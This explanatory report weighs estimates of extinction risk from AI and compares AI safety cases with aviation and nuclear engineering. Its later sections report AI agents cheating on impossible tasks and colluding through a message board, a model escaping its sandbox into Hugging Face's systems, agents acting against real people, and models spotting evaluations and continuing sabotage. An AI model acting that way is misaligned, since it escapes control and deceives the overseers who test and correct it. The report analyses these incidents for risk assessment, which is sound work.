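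The superforecasters earned their strong records mostly on questions about the next year or so, and they did badly at predicting the speed of AI progress. They gave about a 2 percent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave about 9 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute later found no clear link between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and how likely they thought extinction was, so their accuracy so far does not settle which group to believe.

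### Multiplying the steps

In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability that AI systems seeking power in unintended ways would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He built the estimate from separate premises, and each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands how to gain power | 65% |
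| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such AI without unintended power-seeking than to build a flawed version that still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity permanently loses nearly all its power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

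Multiplied together, they give about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

This method shows where people disagree, because someone who rejects Carlsmith's total can say which row they think is wrong. The talk *Will AI end everything* also reaches a number step by step, and the speaker reports that listeners mostly valued it for helping them think about the question themselves instead of deferring to others.

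The drawback of multiplying probabilities is that the total depends on how someone divides up the problem. A cautious person may give every premise a middling probability, and the product shrinks as the list grows. Six premises at 60 percent each give about 5 percent. But the same person could list six things that all have to go right for humanity to survive, give each 60 percent, and get about a 95 percent chance of doom. Carlsmith's list also covers only one route to catastrophe, so someone who also fears malicious users would have to add that risk.

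In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Timothy Gowers describes the arguments as layers: the objections that first occur to people, the standard replies, the answers to those replies and so on. He admits that his objections used to come from the first layer. In January 2025 he argued against Yudkowsky that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill people, and that it was unclear whether AI had wants.

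He has since given up that objection. Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, summarises Gowers's reasoning as a product:

P(doom) = P(W) × P(K | W) × P(A | K, W)

W stands for AI having any wants, K for one of those wants being to kill people, and A for AI being able to do so. Gowers puts P(W) at "basically 100%". He counts an AI as having wants if its behaviour can reasonably be described as pursuing aims, whether or not it feels anything.

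His evidence includes an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a cybersecurity test. The test designers estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents with impossible tasks kept looking for ways to cheat. One of them worked out how to leave messages for the others, and about 1,200 agents ended up on the resulting message board.

This is good evidence that AI agents can pursue an aim in ways their developers did not plan, and it settles the easiest of the three factors. The agents were trying to pass a test, which is little evidence about K, and they were far from able to kill everyone. The formula also leaves out an AI that kills people as a side effect of pursuing another aim, unless K is read broadly enough to include that. Gowers does not try to persuade readers of any position on the risk, because he is "far too uncertain"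 about it.

### How much of the spread comes from the question

Some people count a permanent loss of control as "doom", along with extinction and social collapse. The essay *Varieties of doom* separates seven layers of doom, the outermost of which is only a feeling that the social world is ending. Its author refused to state a p(doom) in public before explaining how the layers differ morally.

The figures so far answer noticeably different questions:

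| Who | Event | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,800 AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 100 years | Median 5% |
| Tournament's superforecasters | Extinction | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Tournament's AI experts | Extinction | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| 59 summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | By 2100 | Median 25% |
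| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | 5%, later over 10% |

The tournament gives some idea of how much the definition matters, because the same people also forecast a lesser disaster, in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent for extinction and 2.13 percent for the lesser disaster, while the AI experts' medians were 3 and 12 percent. Changing the definition therefore made the estimates four to six times higher. The gap between the two groups was slightly larger, with the experts' medians six to eight times the superforecasters'.

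Paul Christiano's 2023 estimates also vary with the outcome being estimated. He gave about a 50 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20 percent chance that most people would die in that time. A journalist could report either number as his p(doom).

Many estimates also assume that somebody builds a superintelligence. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute, gives 50 percent on that assumption. Christiano's warning, quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), adds a further condition. He expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence "without more robust alignment". He could still think the overall risk is low if he expects people to improve alignment first or hold off building superintelligence.

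Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance of superintelligence this century, an 80 percent chance of losing control of it if it is built, and a 25 percent chance that everyone dies if that happens. Their estimate could be any of these:

| What the person is asked | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will people lose control, if somebody builds a superintelligence? | 80% |
| Will people lose control of a superintelligence this century? | 40% |
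| Will everyone die, if somebody builds a superintelligence? | 20% |
| Will a superintelligence kill everyone this century? | 10% |

Writers sometimes also change an estimate's time limit when they repeat it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans was over 10 percent "within the next decade". Shendruk quotes this and then restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030, a period less than half as long.

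Geoffrey Hinton has said that his own impression of the risk is above 50 percent, but that he lowers his estimate to 10 to 20 percent after taking other people's views into account.

Differences in wording could therefore lead people with the same beliefs to give estimates that differ by a factor of eight. But they cannot explain the whole range, because in nearly every group in the tournament, individual answers to the same question about extinction by 2100 ran from zero to about 75 percent. Wording also does little to explain Yampolskiy's high estimate. He counts only extinction and allows for the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence, and both choices should make his number lower than most.

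### Why nobody can score the forecast

A weather forecaster who says "10 percent" on a hundred days can check whether it rained on about ten of them. Extinction can happen at most once, and nobody would be left to check the forecast afterwards. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock held experts accountable by requiring them to forecast something measurable by a fixed date, then waiting for the result. Harford notes that waiting is not fully satisfactory when the forecast is human extinction.

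If people are still alive in a hundred years, that will be strong evidence against Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.9 percent, because survival is 950 times as likely under an estimate of 5 percent. But that evidence would take a century to get, and if he is right, nobody will be able to confirm it. Survival would do little to distinguish between low estimates. It is only about 5 percent more likely if the risk is 0.38 percent than if it is 5 percent, so the superforecasters and the worried researchers could both claim that the outcome supported their estimates.

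Testing a very small probability takes many trials, and humanity gets only one. An event with a 1 percent chance of happening in each trial has a 37 percent chance of not happening in a hundred trials. If the chance per trial is 0.1 percent, the chance of it not happening rises to 90 percent. Even a hundred trials without the event would therefore not rule out either estimate.

Forecasters have looked for ways to test long-range forecasts without waiting for the outcome. In the 2022 tournament, the organisers scored long-range answers partly on how well participants predicted each other's answers. This rewards people for understanding their opponents, but a whole group can agree and be wrong. Tetlock is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI programs forecast disasters of many sizes, from the loss of £1 billion or a thousand lives up to the death of a tenth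 of the world's population. People will be able to check the forecasts of smaller losses. According to Harford, the programs estimate the chance of AI killing around a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050.

Small disasters are a good guide to large ones when the same causes produce both, as with floods. Yampolskiy worries about an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to take over, and small disasters would do little to predict that.

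### Whether to use such numbers at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Shendruk quotes them as writing that forecasters "aren’t drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. Nobody has a record of AI extinctions or a tested theory of them, whereas airlines can count past crashes and astronomers can calculate the paths of asteroids. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and adds that averaging many hunches produces only another hunch.

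This is a strong objection to treating 5 percent as a measurement, and it applies equally to 0.01 percent. It does not settle what a government should do. A government that ignores the risk is also making an assumption about its size, because doing nothing makes sense only if the danger is small or precautions would not help. Axios reports that inside AI labs "10 percent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, though almost nobody would board a plane with that chance of crashing.

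Rough numbers can be enough for a decision. Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction, and a government thinks it worth the cost if it saves at least a million lives on average. With 8 billion people alive, the measure would save an average of 3.2 million lives if the risk is 0.4 percent, 40 million if it is 5 percent and 400 million if it is 50 percent. People who held those three estimates could therefore disagree about the risk and still vote for the measure. Somebody who put the risk at 0.01 percent would expect it to save only 80,000 lives and would vote against it.

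The essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* requires an even less precise estimate. It argues that people should urgently investigate the risk and take precautions if there is at least a 1 percent chance that, within a decade, they will develop a technology that humanity might not survive. This argument supports more research quite well, but it is less useful for deciding how much growth or medical progress to give up, because that depends on whether the danger is closer to 1 percent or 50 percent.

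Gowers has acted on reasoning of this kind. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and then left mathematical research for AI safety, asked him to join the scientific advisory panel of a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers agreed, although he doesn't share Tsimerman's level of concern. He writes that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. The result is the same whether the risk falls from 5 percent to 4.9 or from 50 to 49.9. But the calculation depends on an estimate of how much mathematicians can help, which nobody can test either.

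Harford makes a different objection, that forecasters may accurately estimate the wrong thing. He retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not think seriously about whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Even a perfect forecast would not have prevented a bad strategy. A government likewise needs to know how AI might kill people and what would prevent it.

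Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and thinks better engineering could halve it has reason to spend heavily on that engineering. Yampolskiy thinks no engineering can make a superintelligence safe, so on his view the only policy that helps much is not to build one.

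## How engineers make dangerous systems acceptably safe

In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy rule out 100 percent guarantees of safety, but they say probabilistic ones are attainable and ask, "how much is enough?" Haider likewise recommends giving up the pursuit of complete control and working instead on detecting and correcting unexpected behaviour.

For decades, engineers have built aircraft and nuclear reactors without being able to prove that they will never fail. For airliners, regulators decide how often each kind of failure is tolerable, and manufacturers have to show that their designs meet those limits.

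### Tolerable failure rates

American regulations require that a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, attaches numbers to such terms in its guidance for manufacturers. These are the limits in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024):

| Severity | Typical effect | Tolerable rate per flight hour |
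|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The figure of one in a billion goes back to British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted such faults to cause less than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to suffer a catastrophic system failure and divided the total equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion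 per flight hour.

The target therefore applies to each type of catastrophic failure, not to the whole aircraft. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that a failure at this rate would have about a 10 percent chance of happening at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If the aircraft had 100 such failures, all at the limit, the fleet could expect about ten catastrophes. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

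Engineers usually state the reliability of a reactor's protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, as the chance that it fails when needed. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) report in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the limit was one failure in 10 million demands for Britain's Sizewell B reactor and one in a billion for a later design, the UK EPR.

British engineers also have to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", so meeting a target is not enough if a cheap change would make the system safer. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss such changes. He thinks they should measure software reliability where they can, though he does not think this is always possible.

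### A small fault tree

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often a system will fail. They work out which combinations of faults would cause an accident and how likely each combination is. One common tool is the fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to its causes. It joins causes with "and" if all of them must occur, and with "or" if any one is enough.

Suppose a reactor needs at least one of two electric pumps to stay cool. Both pumps draw water through the same valve and run on mains power, with a generator as backup. The reactor loses cooling if any of these combinations occurs within a year:

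| What has to fail | Calculation | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mains power and the generator | 1/10 × 1/50 | 0.0020 |
| The valve | 1/1,000 | 0.0010 |
| Pump A and pump B | 1/100 × 1/100 | 0.0001 |
| Any of the above | Sum | about 0.0031 |

Multiplying within a row is correct only if the faults are independent. Adding the rows overstates the total, because two of the combinations might occur in the same year, but the error is tiny when the chances are this small.

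The reactor would lose cooling about once every 320 years. The owners could use the tree to decide what to improve. Pumps that never failed would lower the annual risk only from 0.0031 to 0.0030, while a second, independent generator would lower it to about 0.0011. Most of the remaining risk would come from the valve.

An aircraft maker could not keep a part like that valve, because the FAA's rules don't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability. The FAA makes an exception for failures so implausible that any experienced person would agree they would not happen, but manufacturers may not use a probability calculation to justify the exception.

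A fault tree leaves out any fault that nobody has thought of. The FAA warns that engineers who list the ways each component can fail typically identify only the main ones. The agency also considers it infeasible to calculate how likely pilots are to make mistakes, so engineers have to judge whether a crew would notice a problem and respond in time.

On the Boeing 737 MAX, a false reading from one sensor could make a control program repeatedly push the nose down. Boeing wrongly assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Congress later instructed the FAA to act, and the agency's 2024 guidance puts more emphasis on documenting how systems can fail and how long pilots take to respond.

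### Layers of protection and shared causes

Because any safeguard can fail, engineers use several. Suppose three safeguards could each prevent an accident, and each fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If they fail independently, all three will fail together only once in a million times:

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

If a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as a fire, that cause alone defeats them one time in 1,000. The other failures, nine in 1,000 for each safeguard, coincide less than one time in a million. The total risk is therefore about one in 1,000, a thousand times higher than before. A fourth safeguard would barely reduce it if the same fire could disable that one too. Even if only one failure in 10,000 had a shared cause, the risk would rise from one in a million to about two in a million.

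In a common-cause failure, one fault defeats several safeguards at once. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so its ban on catastrophic single failures also covers shared causes. Manufacturers check whether a fault in one piece of equipment could damage other equipment nearby. They also study outside events such as lightning and bird strikes, and look for mistakes in design or maintenance that could affect several systems.

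Shared causes of failure are especially hard to remove from software. A second computer protects against a broken chip, but if both computers run the same faulty program, both will produce the same error. Some engineers therefore ask separate teams to write different versions of a program and have the versions vote on the output. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07 percent of the inputs, but versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

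One reason separately written versions of a program fail together is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose two teams work without influencing each other, and each team's version fails on one input in 1,000. If all inputs were equally hard, the two versions would fail together on one input in a million. But if all the failures came from the hardest 1 percent of inputs, and each version failed on a tenth of those, they would fail together on one input in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001). According to Littlewood and Strigini, experiments suggest that using several versions does improve reliability, but by much less than it would if the versions failed independently.

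### What testing can support

Engineers cannot confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours by testing an aircraft before it enters service. If a system has a probability p of failing in each trial, its chance of passing n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Engineers can be 95 percent confident that a system's failure rate is below p if it passes enough trials without a failure that a system with rate p would have at most a 5 percent chance of doing the same. For small p, this takes about 3/p trials. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 hours therefore takes about 30,000 hours of testing without a failure, or about three and a half years on one machine. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours, which is some 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand machines running day and night.

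Two papers from 1993, one by Butler and Finelli of NASA and one by Littlewood and Strigini, are the classic accounts of this limit. Littlewood and Strigini also argue that someone who has watched a system run for 1,000 hours without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should give it an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours but only about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million.

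Fixing faults as testers find them makes a system more reliable, but with diminishing returns, because the faults that show up most often tend to be found and fixed first. In one military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

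To avoid the limit by testing several versions separately and multiplying their failure rates, engineers would have to know that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Someone who then assumed that three such versions failed independently would think the system more than 300 times as safe as it was.

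Testing is more useful for a system that acts only occasionally, because a computer can simulate many demands in quick succession. Showing that Sizewell B met its target of one failure in 10 million demands would take about 30 million simulated demands without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that faster computers have made very long tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

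Brcic and Yampolskiy are therefore right that probabilistic guarantees are attainable, but a strong guarantee needs much more than a good test record. A rate of one failure in a billion hours is 100,000 times lower than one in 10,000 hours, and engineers need other kinds of evidence to make up the difference.

### What engineers rely on instead

The FAA accepts that nobody can test a complex system exhaustively, so it allows manufacturers to use development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting mistakes in a system's requirements, design and construction. The process must be more rigorous when a failure would have worse consequences. It gives engineers reasons to expect few mistakes, but it does not measure how often the finished system will fail.

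Engineers also try to make systems easier to analyse. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends limiting the number of interacting parts that any one reliability calculation has to include. Other common methods are changing a proven design in small steps and formally proving some critical properties.

A good record with earlier products provides some evidence about a new one, but not much. Suppose a company has used the same method on ten systems and all ten met their targets. By a standard formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, someone with no other information should give the next system a chance of success of

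(10 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 11/12

That leaves about an 8 percent chance that it will miss its target. Combining this record with a long test would justify more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the improvement was not dramatic.

They criticised the aviation industry for requiring systems to have an extremely low failure rate and then accepting weaker evidence because nobody could demonstrate that rate. They thought it would be more honest to keep such a system out of use or to set a less strict target, at least at first, and openly debate whether the risk was acceptable. Some readers thought this description of the industry was a caricature.

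Butler and Finelli warned in 1993 that major disasters would almost certainly become more frequent unless engineers greatly changed how they designed and verified life-critical systems. Airliners now rely on much more software, yet the rate of fatal accidents per flight has fallen. This is good evidence that engineers can make systems safer than they can demonstrate in advance. But much of that evidence comes from millions of flights, including crashes that investigators and manufacturers could learn from.

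### The safety case

In many industries, engineers bring their evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose the owners of the reactor add a second generator and a second valve, each independent of the first. The annual risk of losing cooling falls to about one in 7,000. Their safety case might include:

- Claim: during normal operation at this site, the reactor has less than a one in 5,000 chance of losing cooling in any year.
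- Argument: cooling fails only if both pumps fail, both valves stick, or the mains and both generators fail. These faults are independent, and their combined probability is below the limit.
- Evidence: each generator has started 150 times in a row without a failure, which supports a failure rate below one in 50. The owners also have repair records for the pumps and valves, and an inspection report confirming that the generators are in separate buildings.

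The claim has to be this specific because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions, as the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out. If the owners claimed only that the reactor was "safe", nobody could tell which evidence would count against the claim. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) add that engineers should state how confident they are in a claim, since its assumptions may be wrong.

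A reviewer can challenge any part of the case. If an inspector found that both generators drew fuel from the same tank, the argument would fail even if every test record was accurate, because one batch of contaminated fuel could stop both.

The reviewer may be a customer or a regulator, depending on the industry. Britain's nuclear regulator can refuse to let an operator start a reactor if it finds the safety case inadequate. American aircraft manufacturers submit similar safety assessments to the FAA, which decides whether the design complies with the rules. The FAA can reject a design that meets the numerical target if experience indicates that the supposedly improbable failure does happen.

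A reviewer also needs to be independent of the company that makes the safety case. The FAA delegated much of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing employees, who were checking an aircraft their employer wanted to sell.

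## Whether safety engineering carries over to superintelligence

Yampolskiy thinks this kind of engineering would not be enough for a superintelligence, for four main reasons: partial safety is useless when extinction is at stake, people would get no second chance, the system could fail in unlimited ways, and it might work against its own safeguards. Aircraft designers deal with milder versions of most of these problems, but they don't have to deal with an aircraft that tries to get around its safeguards.

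### How safe would be safe enough

Halving the probability of extinction would be worth a great deal, even though Yampolskiy is right that the outcome can't be partly safe, since humanity either survives or it does not. Aviation regulators similarly decide how often airliners may crash, although each passenger either lives or dies.

Suppose regulators wanted to apply the FAA's limit of one catastrophe in a billion hours to an AI that runs all the time and could kill everyone. If they decided that nobody should face more risk from the AI than a passenger faces from one type of aircraft failure, the limit would stay at one in a billion per hour, or about one in 1,100 per century. If they instead decided that the AI should cause no more deaths on average than such a failure in an airliner carrying 200 people, the limit would have to be 40 million times stricter, or about one in 46 billion per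 century, because 8 billion people would be at risk.

The stricter limit is close to the perfection Yampolskiy demands. Even the looser one is less than a quarter of the 0.38 percent probability that the median superforecaster gave for extinction by 2100. Both limits leave out the future generations who would never be born. Partial safety is therefore a meaningful goal for engineers, but they would need a great deal of it, and testing alone could not show that they had achieved it.

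### What failures in weaker systems can teach

In his 2020 paper, Yampolskiy allows that people may get several attempts at easier control problems, but only one at the hardest. Engineers would use the easier attempts to prepare for the hardest. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* takes this view, describing safety as a science in which people learn from using AI in stages as well as from theory.

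Several incidents in 2026 tested whether organisations do learn. During the July cybersecurity test that Gowers cites, an OpenAI research model also got out of its isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI called this a "warning shot" and tightened its rules for training, testing and release. On 20 September another research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October.

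During a cybersecurity test at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute then paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. It resumed most testing about two months after reporting the incident. After incidents with a new long-running model, OpenAI stopped its staff from using it, rebuilt the safeguards and turned the incidents into tests for later models.

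These responses count against Yampolskiy's prediction that people would shrug off AI accidents the way they recover from a vaccine. Both organisations stopped work and changed their methods, although nobody had died. But OpenAI's pause in September lasted less than two weeks, and the incident that prompted it happened after the company had tightened its controls.

People can also learn only from failures they notice. Rein (2026) points out in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that the recent incidents left plenty of evidence because current AIs are still relatively bad at hiding what they do. A more capable system might tamper with the record. Rein therefore recommends protecting the software that records and displays an AI's actions as carefully as any other critical security system. If that protection failed, people might get no second chance with the first system able to hide its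 failures, even if they had many with weaker systems.

### Failures that nobody has listed

If a general AI can fail in infinitely many ways, nobody can list them all. Yampolskiy admits in the 2020 paper that even his worst case may leave out dangers nobody has thought of. Fault trees can also leave out such dangers.

Engineers partly avoid this problem with devices such as fuses, which cut off the current when it surges, whatever the cause. OpenAI has built a similar control that stops its research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no off switch. The models also stop if the control system breaks down.

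But a fuse detects the surge by itself, whereas someone has to decide to stop an AI. In September that decision took far longer than 35 seconds. A stop order also can't undo what the AI has already done outside the company's computers.

### Safeguards that face an opponent

Three independent safeguards that are each out of action 1 percent of the time are all down at once for only about half a minute a year. An accident is very unlikely to happen in that half-minute, but an AI that could tell when the safeguards were down might only have to wait. It would also look for a shared weakness that defeated all three, whereas a fire would hit one only by chance.

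Computer security is a closer model for this problem than aviation, because its engineers expect intelligent attackers and hire people to attack their own systems. OpenAI has its strongest models work together to try to escape its research environment. This is a much better test than waiting for accidents and shows how well the environment holds against today's models, though a far more capable successor might find weaknesses they missed.

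Yampolskiy distinguishes capability control, which restricts what an AI can do, from motivational control, which makes it not want to do harm. He writes that researchers generally regard capability control as temporary at best. Engineers can accept this and still use restrictions to gain time, as long as something else protects people when the restrictions fail.

### How OpenAI combines its safeguards

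OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out a system of overlapping safeguards. Before a model moves to the next stage, it has to pass a review that covers both the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞 summarises the stages roughly as follows:

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
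| Internal use | Employees, for real work | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| Release | The public | Alignment, filters and investigation of misuse |

Alignment here means training the model to behave as its developers intend. OpenAI accepts that alignment alone cannot yet prevent harm during research, so it isolates the models. Once employees start using a model, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, and OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on alignment. The review between these stages has to show that the model will continue to behave well when it has much more freedom to do harm.

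In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI becomes complex in new ways at each level of capability. A reactor's owners can use records from old pumps to estimate how often a new pump will fail, but AI developers have less reason to trust records from old models, because a new model may be able to do things that no earlier one could.

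The company's limits are also less exact than the FAA's. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, it does not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model with "Critical" capability needs such safeguards during development too. Both rules depend on the word "sufficiently", and the passage does not attach a probability to it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first Critical model in September 2026. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had already cited early signs of this ability and the Hugging Face incident as evidence of growing risk.

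### Attempts to calculate the risk

In 2025 Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment, a method that uses fault trees, to AI. Assessors trace how an AI's abilities could lead to harm, assign each harm a likelihood band and a severity band, and write down their evidence and assumptions. This makes their estimates easier to check, but the likelihoods are still largely judgements because there is no record of AI catastrophes to compare them with.

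Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar structure. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an essay on LessWrong, explains how the report divides up the risk that an AI will abuse its access to an organisation's systems. Anthropic considers eight routes to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or escaping to outside computers. It also separates known misbehaviour from hidden misbehaviour, which could be widespread or limited to particular situations. For each kind, the risk is roughly the likelihood of the misbehaviour multiplied by the harm it could lead to and the likelihood that the safeguards fail.

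Anthropic rates most of these factors in words rather than numbers. It considers severe, widespread, hidden misbehaviour "very unlikely", and thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misbehaviour existed. One reader might reasonably take this to mean a 5 percent chance of such misbehaviour and a 40 percent chance that the safeguards fail, which gives a combined risk of 2 percent. Another might just as reasonably take it to mean 0.1 percent and 20 percent, which gives 0.02 percent, a hundred times lower.

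The factors also share an assumption. According to the LessWrong essay, Anthropic's most important claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without getting caught. Several of Anthropic's other claims treat the lack of observed sabotage as evidence that there was none. If that first claim were wrong, the test results, the monitoring records and the experience with earlier models could all be misleading at once, which would be a common-cause failure in the evidence.

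A developer could replace the words with numbers, but without a better way to estimate them, the numbers would be no more reliable than Carlsmith's. Nobody has yet produced a figure for catastrophic AI risk that would pass the scrutiny aircraft manufacturers face.

### A low risk that depends on limited ability

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from misaligned models as very low but not fully negligible in October 2025. Anthropic's August 2026 report raised the rating to low.

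METR reviewed the new rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

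A safety case that depends on what an AI cannot do fails once the AI learns to do it, however long the AI has run without incident. Before then, developers need evidence that the AI would not try to cause harm, or that their safeguards would hold if it did. METR found both kinds of evidence weak.

The change may be close in some areas. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covers the danger that AI will greatly speed up AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

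Outside reviewers also depend on what companies let them see and publish. For their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but did not remove anything. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more confidential information. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic, to avoid helping other AI developers, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore cannot check much of METR's reasoning.

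Anthropic is also one of the more open companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, gave Anthropic the highest overall mark. The three companies that failed were xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe.

### Models that suspect a test

Much of the evidence for a safety case comes from tests, but an AI, unlike a crash-test dummy, may behave differently when it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

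Suppose a model with a hidden aim would misbehave in 1 percent of tests when it didn't suspect it was being tested. If it never suspected this, it would have about one chance in 23,000 of passing 1,000 tests. But if it suspected it was being tested in 960 of them and behaved perfectly in those, only the other 40 could reveal the aim, and it would have about a 67 percent chance of passing all 1,000. If it passed, a tester who had thought there was a 10 percent chance of such an aim could lower that estimate only to about 7 percent.

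A model may suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. If it had the same suspicion during ordinary work, it might behave well there too. The worst case is a model that can tell tests from real work and acts differently in the two. A 96 percent rate in tests does not show that Mythos 5.2 does this, but it makes good behaviour in those tests much weaker evidence of how the model behaves in real work.

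Earlier results have the same weakness. AISI checked whether Claude models would continue an attempt at sabotage. Mythos Preview actively did so 7 percent of the time, Sonnet 4.6 did so 4 percent and Opus 4.6 3 percent. Opus 4.7 never did, which could mean it was safer or better at recognising the test. AISI recommended caution, partly because models were becoming more aware of tests.

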